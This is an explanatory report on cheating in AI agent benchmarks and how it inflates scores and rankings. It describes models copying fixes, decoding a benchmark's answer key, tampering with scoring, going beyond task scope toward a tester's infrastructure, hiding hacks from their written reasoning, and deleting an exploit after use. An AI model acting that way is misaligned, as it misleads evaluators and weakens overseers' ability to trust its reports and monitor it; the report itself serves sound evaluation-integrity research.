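The Berkeley exploit passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which real models have not done. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the ten best agents on the benchmark's leaderboard solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks in April 2026.

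In their September data, the top ten agents had between them passed 91% of the tasks, leaving about 45 that none had passed. An agent using the Berkeley exploit on every task would have passed those too, so none of the ten can have used it that way.

This reasoning does not rule out cheating on some of the tasks, because a shortcut that works on only part of a benchmark produces an ordinary-looking score. Buntz reported the exploit agent's April result on OSWorld as 73%, which would not have looked suspicious in a launch announcement.

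Wang and colleagues also cite a real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' records. If it could not have solved any of those tasks itself, its score without copying would have been about 61%. But 81.4% is only slightly above the leaderboard scores from April, so the score alone would not have revealed the copying.

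The argument also gets weaker as models improve. When the best genuine score was 50%, a score of 95% would have been a clear warning. R&D World's June table listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, and readers can no longer tell from such a high score alone whether it is genuine.

### How cheating affects a ranking

Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better doesn't need accurate scores, as long as the better model scores higher. Whether it does depends on how much each model cheats.

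In the earlier formula, *S* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, *a* is the share of tasks that a model truly solves and *h* is the share of the rest that it passes by cheating. It fails the tasks that it neither solves nor passes by cheating, so its failure rate is 1 − *S* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

Suppose model A truly solves 60% of the tasks and model B solves 50%:

| Cheating | A's reported score | B's reported score | Apparent order |
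|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model cheats | 60% | 50% | A ahead |
| *h* is 30% for both | 72% | 65% | A ahead |
| *h* is 0% for A and 30% for B | 60% | 65% | B ahead |
| *h* is 100% for both | 100% | 100% | Tie |

If *h* is the same for both models and below 100%, both scores are inflated but the models stay in the right order. The gap between the scores shrinks to the true gap multiplied by (1 − *h*). With *h* at 30%, a true gap of 10 points becomes 7. With *h* at 90%, the scores would be 96% and 95%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In the last row of the table, the case the exploit agent demonstrated, the score carries no information about ability.

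If *h* differs between the models, the order can reverse. In this example, if A's *h* is zero, B overtakes it once B's *h* exceeds 20%. A much smaller *h* is enough when the models are close. If A truly solves 80% of the tasks and B solves 79%, B moves ahead once its *h* passes about 5%.

The defence of rankings therefore depends on whether models cheat at similar rates, and the available evidence casts doubt on that. On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues judged that the share of passed tasks involving cheating ranged from 0% for one recent model to 73% for another, though they did not test the models under matched conditions. These percentages are not values of *h* because they count only passed tasks, but differences that large could easily change a ranking.

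Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring honest success and cheating separately. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this with text versions of games and puzzles, such as Sudoku and Wordle, that contain deliberate shortcuts whose use can be monitored. It plots each model's rate of honest wins against its rate of hacking. The plot shows whether a model is both capable and honest, which a single percentage would not show.

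### Errors that models share

Like cheating, lax tests that accept wrong repairs inflate scores. There is direct evidence on how evenly these errors are distributed.

Dong and colleagues used results from a project that had rechecked the successful repairs of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests. For the median agent, the stricter tests rejected 17.7% of these repairs, which would lower a reported score of 78% to about 64%. Rejection rates ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, but much of that range was due to chance, and Dong and colleagues estimated the real spread between agents at about 2 points. Most of the inflation was therefore common to all the agents, as the defence requires.

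Even so, 2 points mattered at the top of the table, where neighbouring agents were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Among 18 pairs of neighbours with different scores, the correction reversed the order of eight. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already largely noise. None of the 45 pairs within the top ten differed by a statistically significant amount. Dong and colleagues estimate that their method would usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the whole top ten lay within 3.6 points.

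Larger score differences held up better under the stricter tests. The original tests could not separate 23 of the 30 agents from the leader, while the stricter ones reduced that group to five. The correction made it easier to tell strong agents from weak ones, but it still did not establish an exact order.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found a related effect on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Leaving out the tasks its auditing system flagged as faulty raised the average model's score, so the faults had made models look worse than they were. Removing only the tasks with major faults still changed scores enough to matter for decisions based on rankings.

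### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the most developed argument that rankings are more robust than scores. He also criticizes benchmarks, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". An October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, describes him as believing that they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

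Hardt explains the phrase in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet and competed on the same tests for years. This should have ruined the tests, yet the field still made progress. Hardt attributes this to the tendency of a model's rank to carry over from one test to another, even though its score does not. This is a central finding of Hardt's book of the same title, which the seller Agenda Bookshop describes as treating rankings as the "primary scientific product" of benchmarks.

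The evidence comes mainly from image recognition. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs that was the field's main benchmark in the 2010s, and CIFAR-10 is a much smaller set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Popular models rank in largely the same order on both. In a harsher test, researchers assembled ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

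In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford researcher Koyejo cites another experiment, from 2019, in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed. The original scores overstated how accurate every model would be on new images, but they were still a good guide to choosing the best one.

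These experiments show that rankings can survive a change of test data, which is a different problem from the one the Berkeley team found. They did not involve cheating, because an image classifier only labels pictures and has no opportunity to alter the scoring software.

Hardt also gives two reasons why rankings of language models are less stable than those older rankings. The first is unequal preparation. Companies train models on huge amounts of internet text, and one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. A worse model can then rank higher because it "crammed better for the test". Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this remedy. Models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems disagreed at first, but became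 much more consistent after the researchers gave all the models a comparable chance to adapt to the tasks.

The other difficulty arises when a ranking combines many tests. Hardt compares this to an election in which each test votes on the models, and no voting system is free of anomalies. Adding a few weak models to a popular combined benchmark can change the order of the leaders, even though the leaders are the same as before. The order also depends on which tests are included. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, entered Artificial Analysis's combined index in fourth place in October 2026 and lost that place the following week when the index was updated.

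*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studied whether a subset of tasks could stand in for a full benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, the subsets predicted agents' rankings much more reliably than their exact scores, which agrees with Hardt's view. But an agent that exploited a flaw in the harness would have the same advantage on the subset, so a stable ranking does not necessarily reflect ability.

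Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can work as a compass without being a certificate. A company's engineers can use a rough score to see whether a change has improved their model, and if the score misleads them, they lose some time and money. An outsider deciding whether to rely on the model needs the score itself to be meaningful, and a mistake may harm other people. Koyejo also warns that reward hacking can make the compass point the wrong way. Companies publish launch scores for outsiders, so the scores' usefulness to engineers is only a partial defence.

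### Abilities shown outside benchmarks

There is good evidence that models are also improving at tasks outside public benchmarks, which would not happen if their rising scores came only from cheating.

One example is a take-home test that Anthropic's performance engineers have given job applicants since early 2024. Applicants must make code run faster on a simulated computer chip, and more than 1,000 people have taken the test. According to Anthropic's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), each new Claude model has forced the engineers to redesign it, and Claude Opus 4 did better than most human applicants within the same time limit. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its models' abilities, but here it wanted a test its models could not pass, because it needed to tell good applicants apart.

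A model could in principle find a shortcut in a hiring test as well. Mathematical results are stronger evidence because other people can check them without using the software that first scored them. In a computer-checked proof, for example, a program verifies every logical step, and anyone can rerun the check.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a leaderboard on which AI agents compete to improve solutions to mathematical problems. The paper discusses the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For about 40 years the best known arrangement had 582 spheres. It has recently been improved several times, though one of those improvements dates from 2022 and did not come from the leaderboard's agents. Anyone can check a proposed arrangement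 by calculating the distances between the spheres, so an agent that tampered with the leaderboard's software would gain nothing once someone else repeated the calculation.

Such results make it very hard to argue that AI progress is an illusion created by faulty benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about a particular company's score. An agent has to find a new arrangement of spheres only once, perhaps after thousands of failures, and the leaderboard shows only its best attempt. A benchmark score is supposed to measure how often an agent succeeds on a fixed set of tasks. The agent that makes a discovery may also use a different model or scaffold from the one in a launch announcement. So a company whose model produces new mathematics could still publish a SWE-bench Pro score that is 20 points too high.

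## Whether models have cheated on the tests companies report

Critics and defenders of published scores agree that an agent could cheat on most popular benchmarks, but they disagree about how much released models cheated in the runs that produced companies' own figures. Only two of the documented cases involve a published score. The programming model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied enough answers to raise its score by about 5 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got a few answers on a web-search benchmark by unintended means, which added at most a fraction of a point.

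In the other cases, either testers discounted the cheating before they published a result, or the cheating happened in runs that no company had used to promote a model. Some of those runs used the same benchmarks on which companies advertise their scores. Reported cheating rates vary widely, partly because some researchers counted attempts to cheat and others counted only successes.

### Published scores that cheating raised

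IQuest-Coder-V1's claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-benchVerified included the copied repairs that Wang and colleagues cite. The model's developer, IQuestLab, had published the transcripts, which helped outside programmers work out what had happened.

The agent's workspace should not have included the projects' later records, which contained the repairs. IQuestLab had used outdated containers that still included them, according to aicybr's review of the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1*. IQuestLab repeated the test in SWE-bench's official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

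The score fell by much less than a quarter because a model can copy an answer that it could also have worked out. A score of 81.4% means the model passed 407 of the 500 tasks, and it copied the answers to about a quarter of those, or roughly 102. It passed the other 305 without copying. In the second run, when it could no longer copy, it passed 381. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, it solved about 76 of the 102 itself. This estimate is rough because results also vary by chance from run to run. In the earlier score formula, *h* would be about 22%.

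The correction lowered IQuest-Coder-V1's score from 81.4% to 76.2%. That still moved it from well ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (76.3%) to just behind both.

The second case concerns BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that an agent must answer by searching the web. Anthropic disclosed in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice identified the benchmark and submitted answers from its answer key, according to Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*. Nobody had told the model which test it was taking. The Decoder reports that it began with ordinary searches, then flagged the question's structure as unusual, identified the benchmark, and found and decoded the encrypted key.

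One attempt at this used about 40.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, which was 38 times the median. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports a rate of unintended solutions of 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% with a single agent, or about 11 and 3 of the 1,266 questions. Even if the model would have failed all of these questions without the unintended solutions, its score would drop by less than one point. The case matters more as evidence that a model can recognise a public test and find its answers without any hint.

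A third accusation, from September 2026, was about a company's conduct, not a model's. 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026), a Chinese news site, ran a headline saying OpenAI had been caught cheating on GPT-6's scores. According to the article, OpenAI's launch page first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) as 4.2%, then as 2.0% about three hours later. OpenAI restored the original figure after readers produced screenshots. It had also temporarily lowered a rival Claude model's score on a mathematics test by nearly 10 points. The article does not establish why the numbers changed, and nothing in it suggests that GPT-6 Astra cheated on a test.

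### Cheating that testers caught before publication

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported some of the best-known cases in 2025. Wang and colleagues write that METR saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs. That figure cannot describe all of METR's tests of o3, because OpenAI's system card for the model, which summarises METR's pre-launch findings, reports attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts.

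The frequency depended heavily on the task. In one task from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, an agent must make a piece of code run faster. METR found that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs (21%). R&D World reported that the rate reached 100% on certain other RE-Bench tasks, where models could see the scoring function. A rate of 30% is therefore plausible for RE-Bench but far too high for METR's tests as a whole. OpenAI's summary covers earlier versions of o3 and gives no rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 1% figure should not be applied to that model.

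METR gave successful hacks a score of zero, so the hacks it detected did not inflate its headline result for o3. That result was a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes, meaning that o3 completes half of the tasks that take a person that long.

The same rule was much harder to apply to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. For example, the model had extracted information about hidden tests and expected answers. METR does not give a percentage, but says it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The test included more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

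METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR regarded none of the three choices as a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures treats the model as unable to do tasks that it might have solved honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for cheating and produces a figure beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure.

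METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules and the model took it as a shortcut to the goal. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat. It used another AI model to examine each run, so it may have missed some cases.

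All five models AISI tested tried to cheat. AISI ran 475 tests per model, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, which would be about 67 of the 475. Common methods included searching the web for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure.

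The 14.1% figure includes failed attempts, so it does not mean that 14.1% of runs earned a false pass. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and AISI says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results. It found no clear link between a model's ability and how often the model tried to cheat, and it suspects that training methods matter more.

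### Cheating in runs that no company advertised

The most direct evidence about SWE-bench Verified comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2025 it searched records of its past tests with an AI tool, and people checked every successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice. A model can cheat under this definition without breaking an explicit rule. CAISI gives the number of cases for most of the models:

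| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of runs with a successful cheat | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Finding published answers online | 0.3% | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks used) | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks used) | Passing the tests without a real repair | 0.2% | o4-mini five times |
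| CVE-Bench (15 tasks, internal version) | Disabling the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% | Several models |

CAISI ran each of five models once on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Cheating gave o4-mini five false passes, which raised its score by 1 percentage point, and gave o3 two, which raised its score by 0.4 points. The tool detected no successful cheating by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. These rates are lower bounds, but they suggest that cheating had little effect on SWE-bench Verified scores for models of that generation.

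Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, some models edited the tests, but this did not help because the harness restores the original tests before grading. The Berkeley exploit succeeded on the same benchmark because it used a method that this reset does not block. The success rates may therefore be low partly because the models happened to choose methods that did not work.

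Studies of newer models found much more copying. In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tested models on SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting retrieved a known fix for 63% of its successful solutions, according to an automatically generated brief on the Chinese news site DoNews (2026). It found fixes on the public web in 57% of cases and in the project's local history in 9%, so it presumably used both in some cases.

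Cursor then blocked both sources. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 therefore grew from about 12 points to 19. As with IQuest-Coder-V1, the fall was much smaller than the share of copied answers. If its other results stayed the same, Opus 4.8 still solved about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had previously looked up. Some of the drop may not reflect copying, because a web block also cuts a model off from documentation that a human programmer would be free to read.

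These were Cursor's runs, so they do not show that Anthropic published an inflated score. Anthropic reports SWE-bench Pro scores of only about 80% for its more capable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This suggests that Anthropic's own test gave models less opportunity to copy than Cursor's first run, although different scaffolds could also explain the gap. Testers can block both routes. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, the research organisation Epoch AI runs that benchmark without network access and deletes all project history from after the bug report.

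The highest cheating rate across many models comes from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three versions of the instructions and audited each of the 1,518 transcripts. Cheating included searching for published solutions and reading answers from the test's infrastructure. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, which left 26.1% of tasks solved honestly. Only one model did not cheat. The 26.1% figure probably understates the models' ability, because some may have cheated on tasks they could have solved.

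Kouremetis contrasts this with CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench, but CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, while Kouremetis's is a share of passes. As a share of all runs, Kouremetis's figure is about 15%, still some 50 times CAISI's. CAISI tested older models and searched records it had collected for other purposes.

The models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions not to cheat, which listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still earned passes by cheating, and a stricter prompt made four models cheat more.

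These results also cast doubt on some published figures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a pass rate close to 100% on Cybench. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic reported this rate without an audit for cheating, though all of the passes may still be legitimate.

CAISI describes two earlier experiments that also changed the test to expose cheating. Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to pass honestly, and some leading models cheated in most cases. An impossible task can show that a model will cheat, but it probably produces a higher rate of cheating than a normal benchmark, where a model can often succeed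 without cheating.

### Why reading a model's reasoning is not enough

A company could screen its runs for cheating by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. A model might state that it is going to look for the answer key. But training can make such statements rarer without reducing cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut. During training, the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in the solutions themselves increased by 26%.

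Suppose a model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and someone who read only its reasoning could find at most 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts then rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, there would be 126 at the end, and the reader could find only 80. The reader would see a fall of about 10% even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning it. The affected run was not part of any production model, so the 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes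 in its reasoning.

AISI found a similar weakness in models already in use, which often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. For Claude Opus 4.7, the reasoning about the relevant action was usually missing, because the model controls how much reasoning it writes. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it could not check theirs. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

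A screen therefore has to cover what the agent did as well as what it wrote. If a model copies a fix from a website without saying so, the transcript still shows that it visited the site. Checking actions takes more work and requires complete records. Wang and colleagues mention a case, documented by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after using it. A tester who looked only at the finished files would have missed the exploit.

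The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks, according to a report covered in December in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If that holds for benchmark runs, recent scores should involve less cheating than those from the summer. But METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection, and that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the difference.

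## What companies disclose about their scores

Outside programmers could work out what had gone wrong in IQuest-Coder-V1's test because its developer had published the transcripts. When OpenAI and Meta launched new models in September 2026, their announcements gave scores and some of the settings, but no transcripts of the benchmark runs. Launch documents now contain enough detail to show that many comparisons between models are uneven, but generally not enough for an outsider to check what a model did to get its score.

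### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in the first week of September. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, the blogger Marie (2026) compared the scores they published on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. Marie argues that these scores can't be used to rank the models, because the companies tested them under different conditions and disclosed those conditions only in part.

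The table combines the companies' own statements with Marie's account of the methodology notes from Google and Meta.

| Model | Agent benchmarks quoted | What the company disclosed about the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, BrowseComp | Best score at any effort setting; tests run in OpenAI's research environment or through its public interface for developers |
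| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, AutomationBench | Modified tasks and grading on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE | Rivals' scores taken from their developers and from public leaderboards |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | OSWorld 2.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, AutomationBench | "Max" effort setting; rivals' scores taken from Meta's own tests, leaderboards and other developers |

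Companies often copy their rivals' scores. Google said it took one of Claude Opus 5's scores from Anthropic's announcement. Marie believes OpenAI also copied Anthropic's scores, without saying so, because three Claude scores on a test called Humanity's Last Exam match Anthropic's exactly. Marie also reports that OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four of Anthropic's figures. But two of those four differ slightly on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so either the match was never complete or OpenAI has since changed the numbers.

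Marie sees nothing improper in quoting a rival's published score, which can be fairer than testing the rival's model on an unfamiliar set-up. But the comparison favors the company when it tunes the scaffold and settings for its own new model and uses an older or less carefully prepared score for the rival's.

Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ from one announcement to the next. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI's footnotes explain part of the gap. OpenAI used the official grading and only the tasks that work without internet access, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Because the model was the same, most of that gap must come from differences in the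 test version, scaffold or scoring.

The scoring rule alone can change which of two models ranks higher, so a company that published scores under only one rule could choose which model appeared to lead. The table on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page gives each model two OSWorld 2.0 scores, one with credit for partly finished tasks and one without. Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9% with partial credit, but Muse Spark leads by 32.0% to 31.4% without it.

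Version numbers matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Meta's table and 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's. Between those versions, Terminal-Bench's developers added harder tasks, and for version 4.0 they also removed tasks that had become too easy. A reader who saw the two scores without the version numbers might conclude that the model had got much worse.

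OpenAI gave the most detail of the four companies, and both it and Meta published some results in which their models trailed rivals. OpenAI's tables show GPT-6 Astra behind Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam (57.2% to 65.0%) and on Artificial Analysis's combined index (61.2 to 65.7). Meta published an internal test of instruction-following on which Muse Spark 1.3 lost to both of the rivals shown.

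### Effort settings and computing budgets

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason during a task. OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are the highest the model got at any setting. When a company reports the best result from several settings, luck raises the score, as it did when companies tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena.

This effect is larger on noisier tests. Suppose a model is equally good at four effort settings, and each score has a standard error of 4 points, about what Vellum reported for Terminal-Bench-Science. The highest of four independent scores will then be about 4 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if one setting is clearly better than the others, or if the benchmark has more tasks. OpenAI does not give the scores at each setting alongside its main tables, so readers cannot work out the bias.

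A company's highest scores may also come from a setting that customers cannot use. Meta's came from a "max" setting that it was still holding back for safety tests, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. Artificial Analysis tested Muse Spark 1.3 at the lower "xhigh" setting, which was widely available, and gave it 61 on its combined index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1's 66.

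How much computing an agent uses depends partly on effort and partly on the limits testers set on steps, time or tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measured the effect of token limits by scoring each model at progressively higher ones. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

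A low token limit most affects long tasks, which run out of tokens first, and newer models, which gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. With a budget below 30 million tokens, none of the models AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI therefore recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budgets, especially if performance is still rising at the highest one.

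On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI explains in its GPT-6 footnotes that the benchmark's 300-turn limit held GPT-5.6 Sol back, and that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Compared with that score, GPT-6 Astra's is about three times as high, instead of seven.

The hardware allowance can have a similar effect. Some online commenters suspected that a Meta result on Terminal-Bench came from a run with raised resource limits. The software engineer Osmani stressed that nobody had confirmed this and asked Meta to settle the matter by publishing the exact set-up and limits with the score.

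### Whether companies screen their runs

A company can disclose every setting and still publish a score that includes copied answers. None of the 17 footnotes in OpenAI's GPT-6 announcement describes a check of the benchmark runs for cheating, and neither does Meta's model page. The companies may have checked without saying so. Claude Opus 4.6 had found and decoded the encrypted answer key to BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. OpenAI's table includes a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp, with no note on whether GPT-6 Astra tried the same thing.

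In a separate test for misbehaviour, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about GPT-6 Astra's general behaviour, but it cannot show whether the model took a shortcut in the runs behind its Terminal-Bench score.

Companies have been more open about contamination. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites two launches from spring 2026. OpenAI put an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro, noting evidence that models had memorised some answers. Anthropic said in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation screens had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Such a screen could miss a model that looked up an answer during the test or tampered with the scoring.

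Outside testing at launch often has a purpose other than checking the published scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's work to support its view that the model poses a low risk of speeding up AI research, but that work does not verify the scores in the launch table.

OpenAI was much more open about two mathematical results it announced with GPT-6 Astra. One concerned how close together prime numbers keep occurring, and the model helped lower the best known bound from 240 to 186. OpenAI released the proofs, an abridged version of the model's reasoning and material for verifying the proofs, so a mathematician can check them without trusting OpenAI. The announcement included no comparable material for the agent benchmarks.

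### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, announced on February 23, 2026, that it had stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the tasks.

OpenAI's researchers examined 138 of the 500 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced programmers reviewed each problem. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

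The faulty tests mostly rejected correct answers. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task description did not specify. One task was to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of note in Python code. The hidden tests checked for a new function with a particular name, so a working repair failed if it used another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

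Some accounts misreport the audit. The Decoder applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had audited only problems that its model often failed, where faults were more likely. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* said the flawed tests also let wrong repairs pass, a fault OpenAI had not reported. That fault would make scores too high, whereas the one OpenAI did report, rejecting correct repairs, makes them too low.

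OpenAI concentrated on failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides evidence of such tests. People who maintain the software projects reviewed repairs that had passed the tests and would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in such decisions. The repairs came from 2024 and 2025 agents that, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore treats the result as a warning against equating a benchmark score with useful repairs, not as a limit on what the models could do.

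OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination, which pushes scores up. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash recalled the repair, including the line numbers, from a task's identification number alone.

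Memorized information can also help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a setting that the task description did not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes.

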